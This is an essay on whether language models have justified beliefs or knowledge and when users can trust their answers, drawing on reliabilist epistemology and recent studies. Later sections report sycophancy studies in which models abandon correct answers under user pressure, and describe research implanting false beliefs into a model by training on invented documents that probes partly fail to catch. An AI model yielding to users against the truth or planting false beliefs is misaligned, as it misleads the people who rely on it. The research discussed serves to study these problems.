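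A closer parallel would be a model trained only on medical books from 1750, all of which recommend bloodletting. Its beliefs about treatment would be mostly false, and the few true ones would be unjustified in the reliabilist's sense. The model could still give reasons for these beliefs, since the books contain many. It would also seem to meet Goldman's conditions for weak justification, as far as it makes sense to call a model blameless. Yet if the corpus also contained accurate books on geography and arithmetic, training on it might be reliable overall. So whether the model counts as an isolated believer depends on how broadly we define similar cases.

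Whether training is reliable also depends on where the process begins. If we include only what happens inside the believer, as Goldman did in 1979, the process begins when the text arrives, and it is the same for an accurate library as for a library of bloodletting manuals. Training could still be conditionally reliable, like memory, but memory produces justified beliefs only from beliefs that were already justified, and the sentences in a corpus were never the model's beliefs. The alternative is to count the authors and editors as part of the process, much as we had to count the navigation device on the way to Larissa. The reliability of the process behind the model's belief about the architect then depends partly on how carefully the newspaper checked its obituaries.

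A model that can search or reason is less isolated than the astrologer. If the obituary also gives the architect's age and date of death, the model could work out that the printed birthday is impossible. It then has a reliable way to discover the mistake, so one of Goldman's conditions for weak justification no longer holds.

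## What a user needs before trusting a model's answers

A model that learned the architect's birthday from a newspaper misprint can have a justified belief about the date on Goldman's theory, even though the belief is false. A user who asks for the date needs their own justification, since either belief can be justified without the other. Someone who believes whatever any chatbot tells them may happen to ask a very reliable one. The model's belief then comes from a reliable process, but the user's comes from a habit of trusting every chatbot, which is much less reliable. Conversely, a user who checks a model's lucky guess against a birth register has a justified belief, but the model does not.

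In this section, trusting an answer means relying on it as true. *Trust and Trustworthiness in AI* distinguishes reliance from an additional, moral element of trust, which concerns motives.

### Why weak knowledge is little help

Suppose a user asks a model when the last train from Vienna to Graz leaves, and the model gives 9:58 p.m. as the answer. The model has weak knowledge if it believes this and the train does leave then. To check whether the model has weak knowledge, the user would have to find out when the train leaves, and would then no longer need the model's answer.

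This problem is often easy to miss in examples where the weak sense of "know" sounds natural. The teacher who counts the pupils who know the capital of Austria knows it herself, and the friend who asks whether Eugene knows about the party already knows about it. They want to find out what someone else knows, whereas the user wants to find out about trains.

If the model believes whatever it answers, the chance that it has weak knowledge of the departure time is the chance that its answer is true. The user needs some other fact, one they can find out without already having the answer, such as how often the model is right about trains. That record is a count of how many of its past answers were weak knowledge, so weak knowledge is useful to a user when counted across many past answers, even though it doesn't help them judge a single answer.

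### The four conditions applied to language models

Goldman and Olsson argued that someone who knows a thing is more likely to get further true beliefs of a similar kind than someone who is merely right about it. If that holds for chatbots, users have a reason to care both whether an answer is true and whether it came from a reliable process. But the argument depends on four conditions, which Olsson, Tjøstheim and colleagues call empirical assumptions in *The Cognitive Basis of the Conditional Probability Solution to the Value Problem*. These conditions fit a car's navigation system better than a language model.

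Non-uniqueness requires that the same kind of problem come up again. A driver meets one fork after another, but a chatbot user may ask for a recipe, then a tax rule, then the side effects of a drug. If "the same kind" means questions about tax rules, the user may never ask another. If it means factual questions in general, the condition is easily met, but the category then includes subjects on which the model's accuracy differs greatly.

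The same method must also be available the next time. Developers sometimes replace a model without changing the product name, so the user may be talking to a different model tomorrow without noticing. One version's track record may not hold for the next, as the different results of Mythos 5 and Mythos 5.1 showed. People who download a model and run it themselves can avoid this problem.

The learning condition, that people keep using a method that has given them no trouble, is probably too easy for a model to meet. Olsson said that a driver might stop using a navigator after a wrong turning led to a dead end. But a wrong birthday from a model causes no trouble unless somebody checks it, so users can be as content to keep using a bad model as a good one.

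Generality is the hardest condition to meet. It requires that a method which is reliable in one situation be reliable in similar ones, and a model's abilities can be very uneven. Take two invented models:

| | Right about capitals | Right about obscure subjects |
|---|---|---|
| Model A | 98% | 40% |
| Model B | 55% | 55% |

One user asks model A for the capital of Austria, another asks model B, and both get the right answer. On the simple reliabilist account, model A's user now knows the capital, while model B's user only has a true belief, because 55 per cent is not well above one half. If each user's next question has a 20 per cent chance of being about a capital and is otherwise about something obscure, model A's chance of answering correctly is 0.2 × 98 + 0.8 × 40 = 51.6 per cent, while model B's is 55 per cent. The user who knows the capital is therefore less likely to get a right answer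 next time, which reverses Goldman and Olsson's inequality.

They could fairly reply that obscure subjects aren't "of a similar kind" to capitals. But the user then has to know which subjects count as similar, and can't learn this from a right answer about Vienna.

### Computational reliabilism

Philosophers of science met a version of this problem before chatbots were common. A large computer simulation takes far more steps than anyone could check, so scientists can't justify its results by going through them as they would go through a proof. Durán and Formanek (2018), in *Grounds for Trust*, proposed what they call computational reliabilism. A researcher is justified in believing a simulation's result if the simulation is a reliable process, meaning that it yields trustworthy results most of the time. Four kinds of evidence can show that it is reliable without anyone surveying its inner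 steps:

1. *Verification and validation.* Verification checks that the program solves its equations correctly, and validation compares its results with measurements of the real world.
2. *Robustness analysis.* Researchers build several different models of the same thing and see whether a result appears in all of them or depends on the quirks of one.
3. *A history of successful and unsuccessful implementations.* Methods that have worked before count in a system's favour, and methods that have failed count against it.
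4. *Expert knowledge.* People who know the field judge the system and its results.

Durán and Formanek consider expert knowledge a rather weak source by itself, because experts can be idiosyncratic.

On Goldman's theory, a reliable method justifies a belief even if nobody has shown that the method is reliable. Durán and Formanek accept this for the simulation itself, but they think that a researcher who relies on a verification procedure should have reasons for trusting that procedure. A simulation of how neighbourhoods become segregated, for instance, can't be trusted if its random-number generator produces numbers that aren't random. Each check may need a further check, and Durán and Formanek admit that they can't say where the chain ends. So a belief in the result can be justified without reasons drawn from the simulation's inner workings, but it still needs reasons of some kind. *Responsible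 Assessment of Beliefs Based on Computational Results* makes a similar demand on moral grounds. People responsible for a system can't just assume that its results are correct, because an error could have serious moral and legal consequences.

Durán and Jongsma (2021), in *Who is afraid of black box algorithms?*, applied the theory to medicine by imagining "dose-AI", an opaque system that calculates chemotherapy doses. Medical staff can be justified in believing that a dose is right because the system is reliable, even though nobody can say how it arrived at the figure. Adding a second program to explain the first, the usual alternative, requires staff to trust the explanation, and the second program may be just as opaque. Durán and Jongsma accept such explanations only as one more piece of evidence about reliability.

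They don't think a justified belief settles what a doctor should do. Suppose a reliable system reports that a premature baby has a raised risk of sepsis. One doctor gives antibiotics at once, to be safe. Another waits for symptoms, also to be safe, because antibiotics have side effects. Both doctors believe the report, and the system's reliability doesn't show which of them is right.

### When accuracy is not enough

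In *Beyond transparency*, Durán (2025) reorganized the evidence under three headings: technical performance, the scientific concepts and knowledge built into the system, and the wider process by which communities test, debate and accept it. Durán did this partly because of a neural network that Xiaolin Wu and Xi Zhang built in 2016 to classify people as criminals or non-criminals from their faces. On about 1,850 identity photographs, the network scored 0.954 on a scale where 0.5 is no better than chance and 1 is perfect. When Wu and Zhang retrained it with randomly assigned labels, its accuracy fell to 48 per cent, which they took as evidence that the first result was not due to chance.

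Durán denies that anyone would be justified in believing the network's verdicts, because criminality depends on laws and social conditions, and the network represented neither. This is an odd objection from a reliabilist. If the network really could pick out criminals among strangers nineteen times in twenty, its verdicts would come from a reliable process whatever concepts it lacked. Durán makes a better argument in a note, where he questions whether the accuracy would hold up on a larger and more varied set of photographs. Links to established science would then matter because they help predict how a system will perform on new cases.

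Systems often do worse in new places. IBM's Watson for Oncology, which recommended cancer treatments, had some success in the United States, although reports suggest its merits were exaggerated. In South Korea and Denmark, only a fraction of its recommendations matched or came close to those of local doctors. Durán concludes that a system may be reliable only locally, and Buijsman says something similar about belief-forming processes in general.

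The philosopher Paul Humphreys raised another difficulty, that a system might make an error so rarely that its success rate hardly changes, yet so badly that people would stop trusting it. Durán (2025) replies in *In defense of reliabilist epistemology of algorithms* that such an error usually points to a fault in the evidence for the system's reliability. For example, NarxCare, which scores patients' use of prescription drugs, flagged a woman as a drug abuser because her pets' prescriptions were in her name. Nobody had checked whether the system could handle such cases.

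Durán makes an exception for random errors. If a system makes a terrible mistake once and doesn't repeat it under the same conditions, the mistake may be bad luck, and the system can keep its reputation. If it does repeat the mistake, the fault is probably systematic. Anyone can easily run this test on a language model by asking the same question again. But the test is more useful to an engineer looking for the cause than to a patient, because a fatal dose does the same harm whether the error was random or systematic.

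### Who keeps the record

Grote and colleagues doubt that computational reliabilism can do what its proponents claim. They describe its four kinds of evidence as a collection of good practices with no overarching theory to support them. Two of them, the history of implementations and expert knowledge, are useful only if the field already has sound ways of telling success from failure, and machine learning often disrupts those. Judges, for example, disagree about how far they should rely on a program's estimate that a defendant will reoffend. If the experts haven't settled how to use a system, their approval does little to show that it deserves trust, so the theory may presuppose the understanding it was supposed to provide.

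The objection applies to chatbots. A law firm might count a model's answers as successes because no client complained, and its lawyers might have learned the relevant law from the same model. Their approval would then provide little independent evidence that the answers were right. But users can check some answers without relying on anyone's approval. They can see whether the train to Graz leaves at 9.58, and a patient's blood test will show whether a drug has reached the intended level. Computational reliabilism is well supported where users can score a system's answers against events like these, but it is weaker for legal advice or literary history, where the score depends on experts who may be using the system too.

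Even if a system scores well on its own, that score may not be the one that matters. Grote and colleagues point out that a clinician usually combines a program's output with other evidence. Ideally, researchers would run a randomized trial to test whether clinicians with the program make better decisions than those without it.

### The space above the shoulders

Vandenburgh thinks that reliability, however well established, is not enough. He argues as follows:

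1. It is appropriate to believe something only if you know it.
2. A system is trustworthy only if its users are in a position to believe its outputs appropriately.
3. So a system is trustworthy only if its users are in a position to know that its outputs are correct.

By knowledge he means strong knowledge. A reliabilist who thinks that justified belief is often good enough will reject the first step.

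His main example comes from a 2021 study by DeGrave and colleagues. A hospital trains a model to detect Covid-19 from chest X-rays, taking images of infected patients from one public collection and uninfected patients from another. The collections differ in ways unrelated to the disease. For example, images in one tend to show more space above the patient's shoulders. The model learns to use this difference, so it does extremely well on test images from the same two collections and less well on images from elsewhere.

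Vandenburgh asks us to suppose that such a model is still reliable in practice. Someone who believes its correct diagnosis has a justified true belief, but the diagnosis depends partly on how the patient happened to stand. This resembles the stopped clock case, except that reading a station clock is a good method occasionally applied to a bad clock, whereas the X-ray model's method itself depends on luck.

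He finds a closer parallel in beliefs based purely on statistics. Suppose the Blue Bus company runs 80 per cent of a city's buses, and a bus of unknown ownership causes a crash. A court that always blamed Blue Bus in such cases might be right four times out of five. Most people still think the court should look for a witness before it punishes anyone, because the company's share of the traffic has no direct connection with this crash. Similarly, the space above a patient's shoulders has no direct connection with the patient's lungs.

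In a note, Vandenburgh describes a person who states known facts 90 per cent of the time and makes things up the other 10 per cent. He thinks we shouldn't trust such a person, and this seems right as long as the listener can't tell the facts from the inventions. A chatbot is more like this person than like the X-ray model.

### Whether the answer could easily have been wrong

Vandenburgh makes the demand precise using the concept of safety. A belief based on a model's output is safe if it would also be true in similar situations in which the model gave the same output. DeGrave and colleagues created images that combined healthy lungs with the backgrounds of infected patients' X-rays, and the model did worse on them. It could therefore easily have classified a healthy person as having Covid-19.

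Deciding which situations are similar takes judgment. If a patient stands a few centimetres to the left, many pixels in the X-ray change, but the situation is almost the same. If a hacker replaces a healthy patient's X-ray with an exact copy of an infected patient's, the model receives an identical image in a very different situation.

Safety doesn't require a model to ignore everything irrelevant. Vandenburgh gives a tiny example in which a model has to report whether x is 0 or 1, and also receives an irrelevant number y, which is 0 or 1 too. It calculates

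z = x + 0.3xy

and reports that x is 1 if z is greater than 0.5. When x is 1, z is either 1 or 1.3, and when x is 0, z is 0. The model is always right, although a program that explained its workings could truthfully report that y affected the calculation. Evidence that a model uses an irrelevant feature is thus a reason to test it further, but not proof that its answers are unsafe.

Whether a user can trust a model's answers also depends on where the model is used. Suppose a model detects Covid-19 well but mistakes SARS, a related disease, for it. Where SARS is very rare, its diagnoses can be safe. In a hospital with many SARS patients, even its correct diagnoses of Covid-19 are unsafe, because the patient could easily have had SARS instead. Goldman described a similar case in 1976, in which a driver looks at a real barn in an area full of convincing fakes. Vandenburgh suggests that AI-generated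 stories and photographs could create the same problem on social media. If enough of the stories and photographs there are fake, readers can't know that a genuine one is genuine without further evidence.

### The reliabilist reply

Reliabilists can answer that such faults matter only where they make a system less accurate in use. Another of Vandenburgh's examples is a model that tells gulls from warblers by whether there is water in the picture. If 95 per cent of the birds photographed over water at a certain lake are gulls, and 95 per cent of those photographed over land are warblers, the model will be right 95 per cent of the time there. At a zoo where the background has no relation to the species, it will be right half the time. A reliabilist would trust it at the lake but not at the zoo.

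Vandenburgh wouldn't trust the model even at the lake, because it would classify a warbler over the same water as a gull. But this is hard to reconcile with what he says about SARS, where a mistaken diagnosis counts as something that could easily have happened only if SARS is common enough. By that standard, if warblers hardly ever fly over the lake, a correct identification of a gull may be safe. The two sides would then disagree mainly about how rare errors have to be.

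Looking for faults of this kind is worthwhile on either view. A hospital knows how a model did in tests, but it doesn't yet know how the model will do with its own patients. If the hospital finds that the model uses the space above the shoulders, it has a reason to distrust the test score before anyone gets a wrong diagnosis.

Users can also check whether a chatbot's answer relies on a shortcut. Suppose a model attributes a witty remark to Winston Churchill. It may have learned who made that remark, or only that people attribute many witty remarks to Churchill. The second would be like blaming the Blue Bus company for an accident because it runs most of the buses in town. A user could ask about several equally witty remarks by less famous people. If the model also attributes those to Churchill, its answer is poor evidence that he made the first remark, even if he did.

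### Informants and sources of information

Edward Craig's *Knowledge and the State of Nature* (1990) helps explain why a user wants more than weak knowledge. Craig asked what purpose the concept of knowledge serves. People often need information that they can't get for themselves, such as whether a tiger is approaching, but that someone else, perhaps up a tree, may be able to give them. They need a person who is willing to speak, who is likely to be right, and whom they can recognize as likely to be right. Craig suggested that people developed the concept of knowledge to pick out such informants.

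On this account, an inquirer picks out a good informant by a feature that the inquirer can detect and that goes together with being right. Being up the tree is such a feature when the question is about tigers. Having a true belief is not, because the inquirer can't yet tell which beliefs are true. Reliability alone isn't enough either, because even a perfectly reliable informant is no use if nobody can tell them apart from the unreliable ones.

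Craig also distinguished informants from mere sources of information. If you count a tree's rings to find out its age, the tree is a source of information. An informant tells you things, understands roughly why you are asking, and may mention something you didn't think to ask about. Craig tied the concept of knowledge to informants. We don't normally say that a clock knows the time, even though we learn the time from it.

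Chatbots behave like informants in most of these ways. A model asked about the last train to Graz may add that the Sunday timetable is different. But if the user believes the answer only because of the model's record with timetables, the user is treating the model as a source of information, just as BonJour's observer treated Norman like a thermometer. People do this with each other too, for instance when they discount the estimates of a builder who always promises to finish early.

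In *Architecting Trust in Artificial Epistemic Agents*, Marchal, Chan and colleagues (2026) concentrate on how AI agents affect people and largely set aside whether the agents can have justified beliefs. They want agents to demonstrate competence, to be falsifiable and to behave in epistemically virtuous ways. People are meant to be able to verify these properties, which comes close to Craig's requirement that inquirers be able to recognize a good informant.

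### Goldman's tests for experts

In *Experts*, Goldman (2001) considered how a novice can choose between two experts who disagree. The novice can't judge their claims directly, or else she wouldn't be a novice. Goldman listed five kinds of evidence she might use:

1. the arguments that the experts give for their own views and against each other's;
2. whether other experts agree with them;
3. what people who assess experts think of them, including their formal qualifications;
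4. their interests and biases;
5. their past record.

In *The Epistemic Limits of Language Models*, DuVall (2026) applies these tests and others to language models and concludes that a model can count as an expert, but that users have to check each model in each subject. A model that is an expert on organic chemistry isn't necessarily an expert on algebra, and one model's expertise doesn't carry over to another.

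Answering objections well is a poor test of whether a model can be trusted. Goldman thought that an expert who answers every objection smoothly gives a novice some indirect evidence of expertise. DuVall points out that a model can nearly always produce a quick reply, true or not. A human expert would probably not give an answer they couldn't stand behind.

A second source's agreement adds evidence only if that source is at least partly independent of the first. Goldman compared a guru's followers, who believe whatever the guru says, with people who have thought about the question themselves. Two models that learned the architect's birthday from copies of one obituary are like two of the guru's followers. Suppose two models each get 80 per cent of a set of yes-or-no questions right, and the correct answer to half of the questions is "yes". If their errors are independent, both are right 64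 per cent of the time and both are wrong 4 per cent of the time, so an answer they agree on has a 64/68, or 94 per cent, chance of being right. If the second model always makes the same mistakes as the first, the chance stays at 80 per cent.

Published test results are the closest thing models have to formal qualifications, and they have the limits that Grote and colleagues described. A developer may also have an interest in answers that please users, whether or not those answers are true. This is a reason for caution, but it doesn't help the user identify which answers to doubt.

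The remaining evidence is the expert's track record, which a novice can sometimes check even when she can't follow the expert's reasoning. In Goldman's example, an astronomer predicts an eclipse. The novice can't do the calculation, but she can see whether the eclipse happens. A user can test a model in a similar way by asking about things she already knows or will soon find out. Checking a few answers doesn't prove much, though. A model that is right only 86 per cent of the time still has about a 5 per cent chance of getting 20 answers out of 20 right (0.86²⁰ ≈ 0.049). The questions also have to resemble those she can't check, and it may take some expertise to tell whether they do.

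### What a model's confidence tells a user

A human informant can help us judge an answer by saying "I'm certain" or "I'm only guessing". A model's confidence can help in the same way only if it is higher for right answers than for wrong ones. Confidence can be accurate on average without meeting this condition. Suppose a model gets seven of ten answers right. If it assigns 70 per cent confidence to every answer, it is perfectly calibrated, but the user can't tell which three to doubt. If it assigns 99 per cent to the right answers and 90 per cent to the wrong ones, it is overconfident, but a user who noticed the pattern could pick out every mistake.

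Conversation can create trust that has nothing to do with weak or justified knowledge. Heersmink, de Rooij and colleagues argue in *A phenomenology and epistemology of large language models* that chatbots' fluency and use of "I" encourage people to treat them as something like a person, and so to trust them too much. In March 2023, one of the team asked ChatGPT when Leonardo painted the *Mona Lisa*, and it answered 1802, while Google's search page gave 1503. Chatbots are far more accurate now but no less fluent, so fluency is still a poor guide to which answers are right.

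In 2025, Mark Steyvers and colleagues reported experiments in which people read a model's explanations and judged how likely its answers were to be correct. Participants overestimated the model's accuracy, and longer explanations made them more confident even when the answers were no more accurate. When the researchers reworded the explanations to reflect the model's internal confidence, participants became better at telling right answers from wrong ones. The models' internal confidence evidently contained useful information about their accuracy that was missing from their ordinary explanations.

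A model can also signal doubt by declining to answer. But on the obscure questions that Kalai and colleagues used in 2026, three of the four models answered nearly every question, so they rarely warned users of likely errors this way.

Asking twice and accepting only answers that agree worked better in the same test, and it doesn't require the model to report its confidence. But this method can't catch an error that the model has learned thoroughly. If every copy of the obituary has the wrong date, the model will probably give that date both times, and the user will need a source that isn't based on the obituary, such as the birth register.

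## How a model's learned beliefs respond to correction

Suppose the user finds the birth register, which shows that the architect was born on 5 May, and tells the model. Ideally the model would now change its answer, but would have kept it if the user had been bluffing. Plato suggested what allows people to do both in the *Meno*, the source of the example about the road to Larissa. Socrates says there that true beliefs are like the statues of Daedalus, which were supposed to run away unless somebody tied them down, and that an account of why a belief is true ties it down. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Value of Knowledge* illustrates this with a road that at first seems to lead in the wrong direction. A traveller who knows the way will keep going, while one who merely has a true belief about it may lose confidence and turn back.

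Plato was writing about people, so applying his idea to language models is an inference. It suggests that a model's unjustified beliefs, meaning those it holds without reasons, should give way to bad challenges because nothing ties them down. They may also fail to respond to good challenges, since discrediting a reason has no effect on a belief that never depended on it. A reliable process might still have produced such a belief, but that alone doesn't make it last. To argue that reliably acquired beliefs last longer, Olsson had to assume that the believer keeps some record of where they came from.

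### Graded belief stability

A model can be equally confident of two things and still be much easier to talk out of one of them. Dies, Fitelson and Eliassi-Rad (2026), in *Toward a Graded Measure of Belief Stability in Large Language Models*, imagine a model that is equally sure that Paris is in France and that Oslo is in Norway, but also finds it plausible that Oslo is in Sweden. They start from the philosopher Hannes Leitgeb's view that a belief is stable if it remains probable enough to count as a belief given any one of the other propositions that the believer doesn't reject. On that view, a single exception makes a belief unstable. Dies and colleagues instead measure how common the exceptions are:

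γ(P) = (number of propositions x in X for which Pr(P | x) > t) ÷ (number of propositions in X)

X contains every proposition, except P, that the model believes or has no view on. Pr(P | x) is the model's confidence in P given x, and t is the lowest confidence that counts as belief. The following example uses invented numbers, with t set to 0.5.

| Given that | Confidence that Oslo is in Norway | Confidence that Paris is in France |
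|---|---|---|
| Paris is in France | 0.95 | – |
| Oslo is in Norway | – | 0.95 |
| Bergen is in Norway | 0.97 | 0.95 |
| Surat is in India | 0.95 | 0.95 |
| Oslo is in Sweden | 0.20 | 0.95 |
| Stability | 3/4 = 0.75 | 4/4 = 1 |

The researchers estimated these probabilities in real models by training probes to sort a model's internal activity into "true", "false" and "neither". To estimate Pr(P | x), they applied a probe to the model's activity while it processed a sentence of the form "Given x, P". They used invented names to create statements that a model should have no belief about, such as that the city of Norminsk is in Jamoates. They tested 12 models, with 3 to 72 billion parameters, on three kinds of statement.

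| | Average stability (median of 12 models) | Variation in stability explained by confidence alone |
|---|---|---|
| Locations of cities | 0.88 | 46% |
| Uses of medicines | 0.71 | 39% |
| Meanings of words | 0.74 | 47% |

So a model's confidence in each belief explained less than half of the variation in stability. Beliefs that were unusually fragile for their level of confidence in one model also tended to be so in others, although Dies and colleagues point out that using the same statements and the same kind of probe for every model could have produced some of this agreement.

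They then checked whether stability predicts behaviour. They paired beliefs that a model held with similar confidence but that differed in stability, asked the model whether each was true, and challenged its answer three times as a disagreeing user might. After each challenge, they measured how far the probability of the original answer had moved. It moved more on average for the less stable beliefs in 30 of the 36 combinations of model and subject.

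The differences were small, with medians between one and three percentage points. The 95 per cent confidence interval was entirely above zero in only 11 of the 36 combinations, and entirely below zero in one. The measure of movement also ignores direction, so a model that becomes more confident in its answer when challenged counts as moving just as much as one that becomes less confident. A second way of estimating Pr(P | x) ranked beliefs similarly but gave scores much closer to 1, so a score such as 0.88 can be interpreted only in relation to the method that produced it.

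Stability also isn't quite what Plato meant. For a belief about Oslo, X consists almost entirely of statements about other cities, which aren't reasons for or against the belief. A belief could therefore be very stable just because it appeared constantly in the training text. Dies and colleagues also say that a wrong judgment that resisted all counterevidence would be highly stable without being reliable.

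### Giving in to users

Sycophancy is a model's tendency to side with the user, even against its own correct answer. To study when it happens, Yang, Hosseinmardi and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond the Sycophancy Score*, put 200 questions to eight recent models with step-by-step reasoning switched off. On questions with a known answer, a scripted user then insisted on a wrong one for three turns. In some conversations the user only repeated the wrong answer, and in others the user also appealed to authority, claimed that everyone agreed, or expressed despair.

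In conversations about common facts and simple clinical facts, the models ended up adopting the user's answer only 1.3 per cent of the time. This counts against the prediction drawn from Plato. The models needed little reasoning to answer such questions and had no record of where they learned the answers, yet they rarely gave them up. Perhaps repetition in the training text can tie a belief down as firmly as a reason can. Yang and colleagues tested widely known facts, so it remains unclear what happens to facts that the text seldom mentions.

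They also used logic puzzles, in which a model has to combine clues to find out, for example, which pet the Dane owns. When one clue was enough to refute the user's answer, the models gave in 6.4 per cent of the time. When refuting it took 12 or 16 clues, they gave in 48 per cent of the time. Among these harder puzzles, models gave in on 3.5 per cent of those they could reliably solve and 35.5 per cent of those they couldn't. Two of the models, Claude Sonnet 5 and GPT-5.6 Luna, took the test again with maximum reasoning. They solved nearly all the hard puzzles and never gave in, whereas without reasoning they had given in 19.2 and 12.5 per cent of the time, respectively.

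Models gave in slightly more often on the puzzles they could solve, where they could have produced an account of why their answer was right, than on the common facts. This comparison is fairer than one between solved and unsolved puzzles, because models mostly answered both the solvable puzzles and the facts correctly. When a model couldn't solve a puzzle, its first answer was usually wrong too, so it mostly exchanged one wrong answer for another and had no true belief to lose. The puzzles are also harder than the facts, so an account may still help, but the result shows that a belief can be very secure without one.

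Fallacies and emotional appeals were no more effective than plain repetition. Across all the questions, including ones about personal choices that have no correct answer, the models gave in 12.9 per cent of the time to fallacies, 13.2 per cent to emotional appeals and 15.0 per cent to repetition. Most models that gave in did so at the first attempt to persuade them.

In other tests, models gave way much more often. *Agentic Scaffolding Amplifies Sycophantic Behavior in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that asking "Are you sure?" changed 4 to 11 per cent of answers, and that false counter-claims reversed 13 to 27.5 per cent of correct judgments. *Who Flips?* (2026) compared seven leading models and found that counterarguments made some abandon correct answers much more often than others, even when their initial accuracy was about equal. Two models can therefore start a conversation with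 the same amount of weak knowledge and finish it with very different amounts.

### Whether an account holds an answer in place

Huang and Zhang (2026), in *Anatomy of LLM Sycophancy*, came closer to testing Plato's idea directly, because they controlled whether an answer came with an account. In one experiment, they gave Claude Sonnet 4.6 arithmetic problems and replaced its earlier answer with one they had written. Some of these answers showed the full working, and others gave only the final value and the verdict. They compared conversations in which a user then objected with ones in which the user didn't.

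When a correct answer came without working, the user's objection raised the rate at which the model abandoned it by 17 to 32 percentage points. With the full working, the increase was only 4 to 6 points, as Plato would have expected. But working that contained a planted mistake also protected the wrong answer it led to. When users disputed that answer without proposing another, their objection had an effect 29 to 41 points smaller than for the same wrong answer without working. The model partly distinguished sound working from faulty working. With one wording of the objection, it corrected the faulty version in 57 per cent of replies and abandoned the sound version in only 6 per cent. With the other wording, the figures were 38 and 4 per cent.

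This protection may not generalize well. When Huang and Zhang tried new problems, the benefit of correct working was no longer clear, and with Claude Haiku 4.5 it reversed when the user stated the opposite opinion. On moral questions, giving each of nine models a rationale it had written reduced the effect of the user's opinion by only about 3 points. Much of that reduction remained when the researchers substituted filler of the same length that contained claims of careful thought but no argument.

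*The Chain Holds, the Answer Folds* (2026) describes reasoning models whose written reasoning stays correct under repeated pressure while their final answer becomes wrong. We would normally expect a person who still accepts the reasons to keep the conclusion.

### Responding to good challenges

A model that never changed its answer would pass any test of whether it gives in to objections, but it would keep all its mistakes. When Huang and Zhang disputed answers on arithmetic problems, Claude Sonnet 4.6 gave up wrong answers much more readily than right ones, usually by redoing the calculation. It showed numerical work in 15 per cent of its replies when there was no objection, and in 70 to 91 per cent under four of the six politely worded objections. Most of the replies that showed work under those four objections ended with the right answer. Claude Haiku 4.5 mostly changed its answer without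 showing any calculation, and when a user stated the opposite opinion, it gave up correct answers more readily than wrong ones. Both models would score high on a measure of how often they change their answers, although only Sonnet was using the objection as a reason to check its work.

Lee (2026), in *Room to Reconsider*, measured both effects in four small models. Each model answered a multiple-choice question, the user doubted the answer without giving a reason, and the model replied and chose again. If a is the share of first answers that were right, k the share of right answers it then abandoned, and c the share of wrong answers it then corrected, the change in accuracy is

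(1 − a)c − ak.

Qwen3-4B initially answered 66 per cent of the questions correctly. When challenged and allowed a reply of up to 1,024 tokens (text fragments), it corrected 43.2 per cent of its wrong answers and abandoned 13.6 per cent of its right ones. Its accuracy therefore rose by 0.34 × 0.432 − 0.66 × 0.136, or about 5.7 percentage points. With a limit of 96 tokens, it corrected far fewer mistakes and its accuracy fell slightly. A challenge improves a model's accuracy only if its initial accuracy is below c/(c + k), where c is the share of wrong answers it corrects and k is the share of right answers it abandons. For Qwen3-4B with the 1,024-token limit, that threshold is 76 per cent. If a model with the same c and k initially answered 90 per cent of questions correctly, challenging it would make it less accurate.

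Unlike the user with the birth register, the users in these experiments gave no evidence. When Kim and colleagues gave GPT-3.5 and GPT-4o evidence of varying quality, the models reported more confidence if the evidence came from an authoritative source than if it came from an anonymous online post. Better evidence didn't always make their answers more accurate. Even in these older models, confidence in a claim depended partly on its source when they were given it. They couldn't take account of sources in the same way for what they had learned in pretraining, because those sources were no longer available to them.

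### Editing single facts

Persuading a model in one conversation normally doesn't change its parameters, so the next user may get the old answer. Developers who want a lasting correction have to change the parameters. Those who use fact editing look for the parameters that connect a subject with a property and adjust them so that the model gives a different answer.

An edit should also change whatever follows from the edited fact, and Fierro and colleagues describe tests of this. If developers change the team a model gives for Lionel Messi, its answers about which league he plays in and which country he lives in should change too. A person who learned about the transfer would infer both.

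Edits often fail to spread to the logical consequences of the edited fact. *Knowledge Editing for Masked Diffusion Language Models* (2026) made 100 single edits to two models that generate text by filling in gaps instead of writing from left to right. On questions about an edit's logical consequences, one model scored 0.33 and the other 0.50. But those scores come from only nine and eight edits, because the researchers counted only successful edits that had suitable questions.

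Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *Believe It or Not*, got similarly poor results on a larger model, Llama 3.3 70B, with an advanced editing method, AlphaEdit. Among other things, they tried to make the model believe that cakes bake best at 450 °F instead of the usual 350 °F. They split a detailed description of a world where this was true into single sentences and made an edit for each. The edits often changed one aspect or consequence of the fact but didn't produce a coherent belief.

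These failures suggest that a model's answer about which country Messi lives in need not depend on its answer about which team he plays for, even though knowing his team would be a good reason to infer the country. The model may have learned the two answers separately from text that mentioned both. If so, correcting its answer about the team would not change its answer about the country. But an imprecise editing method could also cause some of these failures.

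### Implanting false beliefs

Slocum and colleagues had much more success by training the model on invented documents. For each false claim, another model wrote many varied news articles, textbook passages and research papers in which the claim was true. The researchers trained Llama 3.3 70B on 40,000 of these documents mixed with 40,000 ordinary web pages. They did this for 24 false claims, which ranged from plausible news to the claim that gravity weakens with the cube of distance. For comparison, they tried AlphaEdit and a prompt written to convince the model of the claim.

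They judged how deeply the model held each belief in three ways:

- *Generality.* Did the model use the belief in tasks that never mentioned it, such as writing code for a smart oven or estimating what a bakery spends on maintenance?
- *Robustness.* Did the belief survive when the researchers told the model that it had just been trained on something false, or when another model argued against it for four turns?
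- *Internal representation.* Did probes trained on ordinary facts classify the implanted claim as true?

Prompting passed the test of generality, but the model often dropped the resulting beliefs when challenged. Beliefs implanted by training did well on all three tests unless they contradicted basic knowledge. The model trained on false documents even tried to persuade the other model in a debate, citing details from those documents. The researchers also implanted six of the claims in a reasoning model, Qwen3-32B, and telling it to think critically for longer hardly weakened the beliefs. In one case its reasoning mentioned that 350 °F was common advice, but its final answer was still 450 °F.

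In a stricter test, they implanted 20 false and 20 true facts in a smaller model and trained probes specifically to tell true statements from false ones, including the implanted ones. The probes identified most of the false claims, but they missed all those about events after the model's original training data ended and three of the five about slightly earlier events. These were the most plausible claims.

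These beliefs are false, so they are not knowledge of any kind. They are also unjustified in the reliabilist's sense, because feeding a model invented documents is not a reliable way to produce beliefs. Yet the model can give reasons for them, so they are tied down by an account, as Plato required, though the account is false. The same happened with the faulty arithmetic, where the working made a wrong answer harder to correct.

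It is hard to be sure that a model believes a claim it was trained to believe. *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (2025) points out that checking whether such training worked is essentially the same problem as finding out what any model believes, and that the model might be playing a role or might behave differently in another context. Slocum and colleagues saw an example of this when the model trained on the false law of gravity used it to solve physics problems but could identify it as false when asked to criticize a text that stated it.

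### Correct answers and uncorrected decisions

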